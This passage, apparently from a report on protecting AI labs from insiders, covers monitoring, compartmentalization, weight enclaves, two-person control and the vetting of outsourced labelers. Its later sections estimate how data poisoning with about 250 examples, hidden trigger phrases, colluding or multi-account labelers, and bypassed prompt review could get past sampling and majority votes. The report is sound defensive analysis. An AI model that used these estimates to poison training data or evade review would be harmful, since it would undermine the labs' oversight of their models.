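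xAI presented the software as a way to manage work, and productivity tracking of this kind is a poor substitute for security monitoring. It can show that a labeler was idle for ten minutes, but a labeler who is carefully writing poisoned examples looks busy. Screenshots of conversations with an unreleased model are also sensitive in themselves, so the company has to protect another collection of them.

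### Whistleblowers

Monitoring can also help an employer identify people who report wrongdoing. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the Food and Drug Administration had secretly monitored the computers of a group of its scientists, who had complained that it was approving unsafe medical devices. The agency said it was looking for leaks of confidential information. Its software captured the scientists' messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists.

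An AI researcher who thinks a lab is hiding a danger may need to collect documents and contact someone outside, and software designed to detect theft would flag both. A company can reasonably say that it can't ignore people who send documents out just because some have good motives, but it should limit who may search the logs and for what purpose. A manager accused by an employee shouldn't be able to search that employee's messages.

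Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and it prohibits retaliation against those employees. The law covers employees whose work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it does little for a labeler at an outside vendor. An anonymous channel also protects employees much less if their employer records every keystroke.

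Record checks also raise a fairness problem. A program that flags foreign travel will produce more alerts about people with family abroad, and one that flags arrests will produce more alerts about people from heavily policed neighborhoods. Even if reviewers clear every innocent person, some groups will spend more of their careers waiting for reviews.

### Grievance and support

Monitoring may also create some of the misconduct it is meant to catch. In *Stripped of Agency* (2022), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues surveyed American employees and found that those under surveillance were more likely to break rules, such as by stealing or damaging property. This could be because employers watch people they already distrust, so Thiel and colleagues also ran an experiment. They told half of the participants that they would be monitored, and those participants cheated more on a task than the rest. Monitoring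 seemed to make people feel less responsible for their own conduct, but the effect was weaker among those who thought they were being treated fairly. Cheating on a task is very different from sabotage, but the result is consistent with the feedback loops that Band and colleagues described.

*Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, covers about 1,100 insiders, most of them from federal criminal cases. Only 51 had shown signs of disgruntlement, but 34 of those 51 committed computer sabotage. The count of 51 is probably too low, because prosecutors have little need to record whether a fraudster was disgruntled. Even so, reducing grievances would probably do more to prevent sabotage than theft or fraud.

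An earlier report from the same institute, *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), argued that organizations rely too heavily on restricting, watching and punishing people. It suggested also helping people become more engaged in their work, better connected to their coworkers, and more confident that the organization supports them. In a small survey of organizations, confidence in the organization's support had the clearest link to less insider misconduct. This correlation is based on the organizations' own reports, and well-run places may have both happier staff and better security.

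Bunn and Sagan recommend complaint procedures that lead to action, recognition for good work, and dealing with bullying bosses. They concede that nobody knows how much disgruntlement contributes to the most serious acts, but these measures cost little enough to be worth trying. An AI lab could add paid leave from sensitive duties for an engineer in trouble, modeled on the nuclear program's temporary removal. Labelers would need a different version, because someone paid by the task loses their income as soon as a vendor suspends their account and so has a strong reason to hide a problem. A vendor could keep paying them during a short review, tell them why it suspended the account, and let them respond.

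## Compartmentalization

Vetting and monitoring can miss a malicious insider. Compartmentalization limits how much damage that person can do, because someone with access to only one part of a program can steal only that part.

### How a compartment works

An official creates a compartment when some information, such as everything the government learns from one source, needs more protection than its classification level provides. The official gives the compartment a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents and keeps a list of the people who may see them. Each new person on the list attends a briefing on what the compartment contains and how to handle it, then signs a nondisclosure agreement. Officials call this "reading in." The work takes place on a separate network or in rooms built to resist eavesdropping, where nobody may bring a phone. When the job ends, a security officer takes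 the person off the list and reminds them that they must still keep the secrets.

A clearance means that a person has been judged trustworthy, but access to particular information also depends on whether their task requires it, which is called need to know. An analyst of Russian submarines with a Top Secret clearance is trustworthy enough to read Top Secret reports on Chinese missiles but has no reason to read them, so whoever holds those reports is supposed to turn the analyst away.

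### Manning and Teixeira

Chelsea Manning's leak to WikiLeaks in 2010 included about 250,000 State Department cables. She was an Army intelligence analyst near Baghdad, and most of the cables had nothing to do with her job. But the State Department had put them on a network that hundreds of thousands of people with Secret clearances could use, so she could open cables from Iceland as easily as those from Iraq, and copy them to a CD. The State Department later moved some people named in the cables to safer places. At her trial, the general who had led the Pentagon's review of the damage could not name anyone killed because of the leak.

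Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, so he needed access to the systems but not to the reports stored on them. He shared hundreds of classified documents on Discord, a chat platform, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

His colleagues had seen him reading intelligence and taking notes. Supervisors told him to stop but did not restrict his access or alert the right authorities, according to The Day's *Air Force disciplines 15 people in Discord leaks investigation*. *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (Benjamin, 2023) reports that some members of the unit deliberately kept their concerns from security officials. The wing had also encouraged its technicians to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The inspector general concluded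 that this made it harder for anyone to question a technician's need to know. In a statement released with the report, the Air Force said it had made several reforms and called clearance levels and need to know "two fundamentally distinct concepts" (Defense One, 2023).

Manning and Teixeira both had high enough clearances for what they took, as did everyone whose clearance Jaros and colleagues could compare with the stolen material. Teixeira's job has a close equivalent at AI companies, where an engineer who keeps a training cluster running may be able to open everything stored on it. Encrypting the files can let that engineer move them or back them up without having the key to read them.

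### What the walls hid before September 11

The State Department had opened its cables to so many people partly because agencies had shared too little information before September 11. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar had an American visa and that Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Both were al-Qaeda members, and both were later on the plane that hit the Pentagon. The CIA did not put them on a watchlist until August 2001. When an FBI criminal investigator then asked to join the search for al-Mihdhar, an FBI analyst told him that he couldn't, because of the "wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations.

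The 9/11 Commission found that the analyst had misunderstood the rules. Attorney General John Ashcroft blamed the Justice Department's 1995 policy memoranda. A monograph by the commission's staff called that explanation an oversimplification, according to the Federation of American Scientists. People had apparently come to believe that the wall was stricter than the written rules required.

Their incentives encouraged this. An official who shared too much could lose a job or face prosecution, while the commission found "no punishments for not sharing information". Better incentives would not solve another problem with need to know. The Center for American Progress' *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy* points out that the principle assumes someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. Nobody at the CIA knew which FBI agent would have recognized al-Mihdhar's name.

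The commission had the benefit of hindsight, and a shared file might have sat unread among thousands of others. Still, its remedy was sensible. Agencies would keep their own databases but let other agencies search them, with rules about who could open what. An investigator could then learn that a relevant report existed and ask for it. After Manning's leak, the State Department cut off the military network's access to its cable database, which protected the cables but also kept them from people who had good reasons to read them.

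### Information tenting at OpenAI

The best-known example from an AI company is OpenAI's "information tenting", which the Financial Times described in July 2025, citing unnamed people close to the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarizes that article, reports that only people read into a project could get information about it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, the company had developed o1, its first reasoning model, this way in 2024 under the codename "Strawberry". TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* reports that only approved staff could discuss o1 in shared office areas.

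OpenAI also kept some systems offline, blocked unapproved internet connections, and put fingerprint scanners on sensitive rooms. A person close to its security team said that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had prompted it to be "much more rigorous", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. But OpenAI told reporters that no particular incident was behind the changes. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of training a rival model on the answers of OpenAI's models. Tenting would have done little to prevent that, because a competitor can collect a public model's answers without an insider's help.

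Tenting made it harder for teams to work together. "You either had everything or nothing," one person said of the early period, though the company later got better at giving people access to one project but not others. Other labs have said less about how they divide information among staff. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights, a control that the strictest proposals also include.

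### Sharing an idea across compartments

Weights are large files that a company can keep in a few places. Ideas about how to train a model are harder to contain, because a researcher can explain one in conversation. These ideas are also valuable. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

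RAND had defined five security levels for AI developers, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the levels to training methods, using a literature review and expert judgment. They illustrate the adapted levels with a fictional Dr. Chen, who chooses training data at a lab where another team has found a much cheaper way to train models. She needs to know how well the new method works with different kinds of data.

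| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What an attacker gets through her |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | A colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The full recipe |
| SL1 | She opens the other team's files, as any employee could | The full recipe |
| SL2 | Her manager asks, and the other team's leader writes a summary | The summary and her own team's work |
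| SL3 | Someone in the recipe's compartment writes a summary without the method, and software logs the transfer | The same, but repeated requests raise an alarm |
| SL4 | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark | The same, but the company can trace a leaked copy to her |
| SL5 | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, and the summary arrives on a storage device | The same, with no network path to the recipe |

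The largest improvement for the least money seems to come at SL2, which requires no new technology. The team leader only has to ask what Dr. Chen needs the recipe for. But from SL2 onward she depends on someone else to judge what is relevant to her work. If the recipe fails on a kind of data that only her team understands well, neither team may notice, because the people who know the recipe don't know the data. The 9/11 inquiries found the same problem, though here the usual result would be wasted computing power or a missed discovery.

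The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that strict compartments would improve security but be expensive, and they disagreed about whether the security was worth the expense. A lab could reduce the cost by adopting the 9/11 Commission's idea of a catalog where staff can look up which team works on which problem, but not the methods it uses. The catalog would also help a spy decide whom to approach, so a lab worried about the most capable states might leave out its most sensitive projects.

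AI assistants can defeat compartmentalization. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a lab's whole codebase could show users material from compartments they aren't in. A model trained on secret files is harder to control because the secrets become part of its weights. Fortune (2026) raised the same concern about intelligence agencies, where analysts' assistants could end up holding all of the agency's information. The safest approach is probably to leave compartmented files out of training and let an assistant open only the files its user may open.

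### Weight enclaves

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes much stricter separation for the weights of a lab's most capable models. It is a preliminary draft, written with advice from security staff at several labs, and is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

The lab would run its sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the model's weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. The computers there would run only tested, cryptographically signed code. Any work that needs access to the weights would happen inside the enclaves, including training, running the model, and interpretability research, which studies the model's internal workings.

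Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave an enclave, so that copying the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, or two terabytes. An ordinary ten-gigabit connection could copy them in under half an hour. At a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, copying them would take about 230 days.

The limit also applies to the model's answers. At roughly four bytes per token, 100 kilobytes a second is enough for about 500 copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens a second. A lab that wanted to use the output of 50,000 copies would need a limit 100 times higher, and a thief who used the whole connection could then copy the weights in a little over two days. The thief would have to copy much more slowly to avoid attention, but the example shows why Thiergart and colleagues want to limit outgoing data. One of their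 suggestions is to let the strongest model write only a plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out.

Most early-stage research would have to happen outside the enclaves. Researchers could write prototypes elsewhere on the closed network, and AI models could run experiments there on restricted machines. Interpretability researchers would have a harder time. They often try something on a model, look at the result and immediately try something else, but the draft prohibits interactive coding inside an enclave. If every idea has to be tested and signed first, this control could slow some AI safety research, even though it is meant to make AI safer.

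Contractors who label from home could not chat with a model on a network that has no outside connections. The lab would have to send out batches of answers for rating, or bring labelers into windowless rooms where only staff in the highest sensitivity tier may go without an escort. Neither would be practical for 50,000 people, so a lab would probably do most of its labeling with less sensitive models. An enclave also does little to stop someone from leaking a training method or a dangerous answer, since either could fit in a few kilobytes.

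### How vendors divide labeling

Labeling companies already divide information, though probably more for commercial reasons than for national security. They split projects into small tasks, hide the client's name, and reserve some tasks for workers with particular qualifications.

Online workers helped train AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon program to sort through drone video, without knowing they were working for Google or the military. In October 2017 Google, which was building the software, sent satellite images to a company called CrowdFlower, according to The Intercept (2019). CrowdFlower's workers marked objects in the images so that the software could learn to tell buildings from trees. An account executive confirmed that the workers did not know who the client was, and said most clients chose to stay anonymous. Such sites paid as little as a dollar an hour, and CrowdFlower had many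 users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia. The Intercept doesn't say whether any of them worked on Maven, but hiding a client's name does not keep a foreign worker from seeing the images.

Appen, an Australian company, told its workers just as little. The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, found that the US military awarded Appen $17 million in contracts between 2005 and 2020. Ismail, a Somali refugee in Kenya, transcribed unrelated clips for the company, some about two minutes long. The platform hid even the project manager's name, and some managers did not know how clients would use the data either. The reporters could not establish whether Ismail's work was for the military.

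Compartmentalization works less well when the task reveals its purpose. In *Done Data Work?*, Kauffman (2026) describes marking whales and tortoises in aerial images for a client called GeoHIVE. One day the instructions were to mark border crossings, with pictures of footpaths in a desert. Kauffman stopped, looked into the client and found that its owner had contracts with the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. An honest worker had no reason to do that research until the task became disturbing, but a foreign intelligence officer would have done it on the first day.

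### What workers lose

A person who joins a classified program knows that they are working for the government and can decline, a choice Kauffman and the Maven workers never had. When Google's employees learned about Maven, several quit and many others protested, and Google did not renew the contract. The CrowdFlower executive knew of no complaints from the workers who had labeled the images. Those workers had less job security than Google's engineers, so they might have kept quiet even if they had known about Maven.

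Any client can use the same secrecy. GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* describes an earlier Bureau investigation that found gig workers had unknowingly helped build AI systems used to suppress dissent in Russia. Supporters of secrecy can reply that a military or a lab has real enemies, and that telling thousands of anonymous workers about a project is much the same as publishing it.

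Workers could have a choice without learning many secrets. Kauffman points out that platforms already ask workers which phone they own and use the answers to assign tasks, so they could also ask whether workers object to work on weapons or surveillance. The platform would then not offer those tasks to anyone who objected. Nobody would have to learn the client's name, and workers who did not object still wouldn't know which of their tasks were military. A vendor can also rule out such work, as a Bulgarian data company does, according to Global Voices' *‘I hope this isn’t for weapons’* (2025).

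Telling workers more might improve their work. At Los Alamos during the Second World War, young army engineers ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. The physicist Richard Feynman, who took over the group, recalled that the engineers had finished three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them they were helping to build a bomb, they finished nine in the next three months. The new supervisor may deserve some of the credit, and the story rests on Feynman's memory. But a labeler who grades medical answers would probably grade them better knowing whether the answers are meant for doctors or patients.

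### Bad data from assigned work

Splitting up labeling work protects reasonably well against theft and leaks. A labeler who sees 40 unrelated questions a day can't reveal much about a lab's plans, and one who doesn't know the client has less to sell. But a vendor can undo this protection by leaving its project documents open on the web.

Dividing the work does much less to prevent data poisoning, because each labeler still has to submit work. Assigning tasks at random helps a little, since it keeps labelers from choosing topics that suit their purpose. Hiding the client's name may also hinder someone who wants to sabotage a particular lab, unless the model's responses reveal who made it.

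Separate pools for sensitive subjects can make it easier to poison training data. Suppose three colluding labelers get into a pool of 6,000 people, and three randomly chosen people judge each comparison by majority vote. In 100,000 comparisons, the colluders probably wouldn't hold two of the three votes even once. In a specialist pool of 60, they would hold at least two votes in about 500 of those comparisons. A lab that creates a small pool for biology or weapons questions therefore needs to vet its members more carefully than it vets ordinary labelers, both to protect the secrets they see and to prevent poisoning.

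Compartmentalization can also hide a pattern from reviewers. A backdoor might depend on an odd phrase that appears in 250 examples spread across several accounts and projects. A reviewer who sees only one project might see the phrase twice and not find it suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until software has screened it, with people reviewing whatever the software flags. They admit that no existing method reliably detects poisoning by a skilled attacker.

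A lab could give a small team permission to search all the training data but not change it. The team would have a better chance of noticing the phrase, and none of its members could poison the data. But they could read far more than almost anyone else at the company, which is the kind of access Manning had.

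## Two-person control

A team that searches all of a company's training data must be able to read it, and an engineer who moves model weights between data centers must be able to copy them. Compartments can't do much about people whose jobs require such access. Two-person control lets them keep the access but stops them from using it alone.

### The nuclear rule

The Department of Defense's two-person rule applies whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Each person must be able to spot a wrong act by the other. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) explains how a base should apply the rule. Each unit marks out "no-lone zones", where nobody may work alone. Both members of a team must be certified under the reliability program, know the task's safety requirements, have completed safety training, and be assigned to the task. If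 one starts to do something wrong, the other must stop it immediately and report it.

A unit has to report a violation whenever a lone person in the zone had the opportunity to tamper with the weapon, even if nobody touched it. A team member may briefly go out of sight if the work makes that unavoidable. Otherwise, teams can depart from the two-person rule only when the weapon's safety rules allow it, or in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon. War exercises don't count as emergencies.

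Some provisions prevent weak pairings. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, and the guard who controls entry to a zone can't serve as the second person for someone inside. People with "Sigma 14" access know how someone might defeat a weapon's safeguards against unauthorized use, and the Department of Defense bars them from teams that could reach a weapon. Foreign nationals may serve on teams with American units at allied bases, but the host country has to run an equivalent reliability program.

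Even two qualified officers who agreed to start a war couldn't launch a missile on their own, because they would also need a code sent from outside.

### The NSA after Snowden

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General. He was a system administrator, a job much like Jack Teixeira's. In June 2013, the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency had about 1,000 system administrators, The Washington Times (2013) reported.

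A month later Alexander announced a "two-man rule". An administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and server rooms would stay locked unless two people entered together, according to CBS News' *Officials say new anti-leak measures set at NSA*. The security writer Bruce Schneier pointed out in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* that the Navy had done something similar with its encryption keys after John Walker sold them to the Soviet Union.

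The NSA has not published what the rule cost. Alexander said the agency had about 15,000 sites to fix and some small ones had only one administrator. He also said the rule "makes our job more difficult", according to The New York Times. As a rough illustration, if 1,000 administrators spent a fifth of their time on work that needed a second person, the agency would need the equivalent of 200 more administrators, plus the extra people at the small sites.

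In 2016 the Inspector General audited seven of the 40 security measures that the NSA had adopted after Snowden's leak. The audit found that the agency had only partly implemented two-person control of data centers, although Government Executive (2017) listed it among the four measures that the agency had implemented. At three of the four sites they visited, the auditors found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment inside the data centers. If two people entered such a room together, one could open a rack while the other was busy elsewhere.

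The NSA had also planned to reduce the number of people with privileged access, but it had not known how many there were before the leak. The number rose steadily after the agency made people reapply. In its reply to the auditors, the NSA said it had to balance security against mission needs that changed daily, and that no single measure could remove the risk.

The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2020) still listed two-person controls at data centers and equipment rooms as "not properly implemented", and the *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) repeated the finding in the same words, almost nine years after Alexander's announcement. Neither report gives the number of sites that failed, so the rule may work well at most of them. No public evidence shows whether it has stopped a leak. But an AI company should expect the rule to take years to establish,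 even with a strong reason to hurry.

The NSA introduced two-stage authentication for administrators at about the same time, and people sometimes confuse it with two-person control. Two-stage authentication makes one person prove their identity in two ways, such as a password and a card. It helps against an outsider with a stolen password, but it wouldn't stop an administrator from stealing.

### How much a second person helps

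Suppose each of two people is malicious with probability *p*, independently of the other. The chance that both are malicious is then *p* squared, or one in a million if *p* is one in 1,000.

This is far too optimistic if a malicious person can recruit their partner. If recruitment succeeds with probability *c*, the chance that a particular person is malicious and recruits their partner is *p* times *c*. With *c* at 10 percent, this is one in 10,000, or 100 times the first figure. Either person could do the recruiting, so the risk for the pair is about double. The risk without the rule also about doubles, because either person could act alone. The rule therefore cuts the risk about tenfold, which is well worth having but much less than the first calculation suggests.

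The most useful public evidence on *c* comes from the Software Engineering Institute's collection of about 1,100 malicious insiders. Of these, 128, or 11.5 percent, had colluded with at least one other insider. It is unknown whether another 123 had colluded with anyone. If all of them had colluded with other insiders, the share would be about 23 percent. Bunn and Sagan cite a separate database of crimes at guarded facilities, in which about 10 percent of the crimes were insider conspiracies.

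None of these figures is really an estimate of *c*, because most of the insiders presumably could act alone. If their employers had required a second person, some would have given up and others would have looked for an accomplice. The share of crimes that involve collusion would then probably rise, even if the number of crimes fell. The chance that recruitment succeeds is harder to guess. Someone who needs an accomplice will try harder to find one, but each person they approach might report them. In MITRE's experiment with fake recruiters, employees didn't report most of the suspicious messages, and they might be even slower to report a friend.

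Companies could make it harder for an insider to recruit an accomplice by having software assign the second person at random from a qualified group. An insider free to choose could pick a close friend or a colleague in debt. Random assignment works best for rare acts. If one of 20 people in the group is an accomplice, an insider who makes a request every workday will get the accomplice about once a month, and can save the theft for that day.

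Many security managers seem to underestimate collusion. Bunn and Sagan describe a survey of nuclear security experts in which most thought a lone insider was a highly credible threat, but nobody said the same of several insiders working together. Yet in 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

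An honest partner may also miss a wrong act. If this happens with probability *m*, a malicious person gets past the rule with probability *c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*. With *c* at 10 percent and *m* at 30 percent, that probability is 37 percent, so the rule reduces the risk by less than a factor of three. Training the second person to recognize a wrong act would then reduce the risk more than preventing collusion entirely. The nuclear rule's requirement that both people understand the task is therefore essential, but it is also the part a company in a hurry would be most tempted to drop.

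### Coercion and carelessness

In the Northern Bank robbery, thieves dressed as policemen to get into the homes of two managers, then took their families hostage. Both managers may have been honest, in which case no estimate of *p* would have predicted the theft. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of major crimes that found such coercion often works.

Requiring two managers still made the robbery harder, because the thieves had to control two households at once. It would have been harder still if they hadn't known which two managers to target. For the most sensitive acts, a lab could require approval from a second person in another city, chosen that day. It could also give staff a discreet way to signal that someone is threatening them, and require a delay of a day or two before any large copy of the weights leaves a building. The delay would also help against accomplices, because someone else would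 have time to notice the request.

Adding people can also weaken security. In a 2004 article that Bunn and Sagan cite, Sagan argued that more guards may make a nuclear site less secure. Each new guard is another possible insider. At guarded non-nuclear sites in one database, guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts. People also take less care when they think someone else is checking, as happened with Nidal Hasan's emails. Managers who feel better protected may also take more risks.

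This loss of care could make two reviewers less effective than one. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 90 percent of harmful changes. If a company adds a second reviewer, and each relaxes enough to catch only 60 percent, together they catch 84 percent at best, and the company pays twice as much for worse protection. Giving the two reviewers different things to check would help, because neither could then assume that the other had done their part.

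Two-person control has the advantage over vetting and monitoring that it doesn't require anyone to look into an employee's debts, relatives or health, and it treats citizens and foreign nationals alike. It can also protect honest staff, because an engineer who copied model weights while a partner watched has a witness if the weights later turn up somewhere else. However, it takes more time, and experienced people may resent having to wait for a colleague's permission.

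### Copying model weights

In AI training, the two-person rule is probably best applied to copying model weights. Copying is rare compared with ordinary engineering work, easy to define, and impossible to reverse once a thief has the copy. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, lists "two-party authorization for model weight access" among more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers other than states. In its accompanying report, Anthropic conceded that its first implementation would almost certainly be imperfect. For defense against the most capable states, the *Security Architecture Overview* of the proposed SL5 standard calls for two people to authorize critical operations on the protected models. It also calls for two-person control in the rooms where staff can reach those models, even for people who have passed the strictest vetting.

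In software, the second person usually approves a request from their own computer instead of standing beside the first. This takes less time, but the approver can only judge what is on the screen. A request for "access to the weights for four hours" gives them little to judge. A request to copy one named file to one named machine is much easier to check, and the system can block anything else. The approver also needs to know whether the stated purpose makes sense, so a manager who approves 50 requests a day without reading them doesn't really count as a second person.

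Whoever administers the approval system could create a fake approver or switch the check off, so changes to that system need two people as well. The physical machines need the same protection, because an engineer could bypass the approval system by removing a drive from an unlocked rack. Some emergencies will require a fast way around the rule. The Air Force's definition of an emergency is a good model, and a company could also automatically alert several people whenever someone uses the exception.

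Senior staff need to follow the rule too. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that the industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. That would be difficult, because an approver who refuses the boss may risk their job. It would help if some approvers reported to the board.

### Code and prompt changes

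Many software companies already use code review, a weaker form of two-person control in which a second engineer reads a change before it takes effect. Reviewers mostly look for honest mistakes. They usually know the author and want to get back to their own work, so they may well approve a harmful change that looks well written.

Review can also fail because someone bypasses it. On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody at xAI changed the prompt, or standing instructions, for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. The chatbot began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which the company called the change unauthorized and admitted that someone had "circumvented" its review process for prompts.

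This was the second such case in three months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that in February, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and that an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made an unapproved change. After the May incident, xAI promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also said it would publish its prompts and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

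xAI did not say who made the May change or how they got around the review, so it is hard to know which of these measures would have stopped it. The person may have used an emergency procedure, found a technical gap, or had enough authority that nobody objected. The case does suggest that a written review policy isn't enough. The computers that run the chatbot should reject any prompt that lacks a valid approval from a second person, whoever submits it.

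Publishing the prompts lets outsiders review changes too, but only after the changes take effect. This takes little effort because prompts are short and readable. A company can't get the same review by publishing its weights, and it would rarely want to publish its training data. The May change was easy to notice because it produced bizarre answers in public. A change that slightly softened a chatbot's answers about one company might have lasted much longer.

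### Approving training data

A second person can read a whole prompt in a few minutes but can't read all of a large dataset before approving it. In experiments on small models, poisoning worked with about 250 documents. If an engineer hides that many poisoned examples in a set of 100,000, a reviewer who reads 500 random examples has about a 71 percent chance of seeing at least one. In a set of a million, the chance falls to about 12 percent. The reviewer must also recognize the example as malicious, which may be difficult if it looks like ordinary bad writing.

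Reading a sample is still worthwhile, but the second person should probably spend more time checking where the data came from, what changed since the last version, and which examples the filters removed or let through. The engineer who writes a filter shouldn't also approve the data that passes it.

The lab also has to train on the same data that was approved. The Air Force puts tamper-evident seals on some weapon parts, has two-person teams install and check them, and keeps unused seals with people who don't install them. A lab can do something similar by computing a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved dataset, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single example. Someone other than the engineer who prepared the data would store the code, and the training software would not start if the data no longer matched it.

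### Several labelers per item

Labelers make far too many judgments for a company to have two people sit together for each one. Majority voting is a statistical version of two-person control, in which the company accepts that a few bad judgments will get through.

Suppose a fraction *q* of labelers are malicious and always vote for the worse answer, while honest labelers always choose the better one. With three labelers chosen at random, the worse answer wins if at least two are malicious, which happens with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³. The table shows the expected number of bad labels in 100,000 comparisons.

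| Malicious labelers | One judgment each | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 30 | 1 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 2,800 | 860 |
| 30% | 30,000 | 21,600 | 16,300 |
| Labor cost | 1× | 3× | 5× |

A majority vote among three labelers reduces bad labels from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent when 1 percent of labelers are malicious, but only from 10 percent to 2.8 percent when 10 percent are. Voting therefore works very well against a few bad labelers but is much less useful once a vendor has many.

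Honest disagreement makes the protection weaker than the table suggests, because many comparisons are close enough that careful people will differ. If honest labelers pick the worse answer a fifth of the time, three honest labelers will choose it by majority in about 10 percent of comparisons. If a malicious labeler replaces one of them, the figure rises to 36 percent. One malicious labeler can therefore change many results without an accomplice, especially on difficult questions, where the outcome would surprise nobody.

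One person with many accounts can defeat the vote. If 1,000 accounts belong to 1,000 different people and only one of them is malicious, that person can never hold two of the three votes on an item. If that person instead controls 100 of the accounts, perhaps by renting them, they will hold a majority on about 2,800 of the 100,000 comparisons. The pool then has only one malicious person among 901, but the result is the same as if 100 of 1,000 labelers were malicious. Checking that each account belongs to a different person, and that the same person is still using it, would address the cause, while paying for more votes per item is an expensive response.

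Collecting three judgments per comparison instead of one also triples the labor cost. The extra judgments correct some honest mistakes, so a company may want them for quality anyway. But the same money could buy single judgments on three times as many comparisons. A lab that needs virologists may also not be able to find three for every question.

Voting doesn't work for written answers, because three people asked to write a reply will produce three different replies. Instead, a second person has to review each answer. That reviewer often works for the same vendor, and if the vendor pays by the task, the quickest way to earn more is to approve everything. The company could occasionally insert answers it knows are bad to see whether the reviewer rejects them.

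A cheaper compromise for rankings is to collect three judgments on a random tenth of the comparisons, which adds only 20 percent to the labor cost. The company can then see how often each labeler disagrees with the others. If a labeler judges 2,000 comparisons and deliberately gets 250 wrong, the sample would include about 25 of those errors, enough to stand out if the comparisons were fairly easy. But a labeler who gets only 20 wrong would have about two in the sample, which looks like ordinary error, and 13 such labelers could together produce more than 250 bad labels.

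## Labelers: what outsourced and gig work allows

Majority votes and spot checks work only if a company knows how many people are behind its accounts. An AI company that buys labeling usually leaves tracking this to a vendor, which may recruit thousands of strangers for a project and drop them a week later. Classified programs have little experience with such a workforce, because they decide early whom to trust and often keep those people for years.

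### The workforce in 2026

Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI are among the best-known vendors, and their rivals include Handshake and Micro1. Josh Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 of their workers for a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, though that probably counts everyone who has signed up. For comparison, roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its feedback platforms over eleven months.

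Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91 percent of it from companies that build models. It pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026), which summarized a report by The Information. If 30,000 people worked each week and shared that money equally, each would get around $525 a week. This rough average suggests that many of them work part time.

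Labelers' hourly pay in 2023 ranged from about $1 in Kenya to $25 or more in the United States, according to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a summary of an earlier Verge investigation. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for attorneys. The sociologist Antonio Casilli found that labelers are generally between 18 and 30 and mostly live in low-wage countries, though AFP notes that the industry is expanding in the United States and Europe.

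The high rates reflect a change in what labs buy. Dzieza explains that ordinary ratings produced chatbots that sounded smart but were unreliable, except in programming, where software can test whether the code works. Labs now pay professionals to create similar tests for law, finance and other fields. A worker writes a difficult request, an ideal answer, and a rubric, which is a detailed checklist for grading other answers. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes these experts as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

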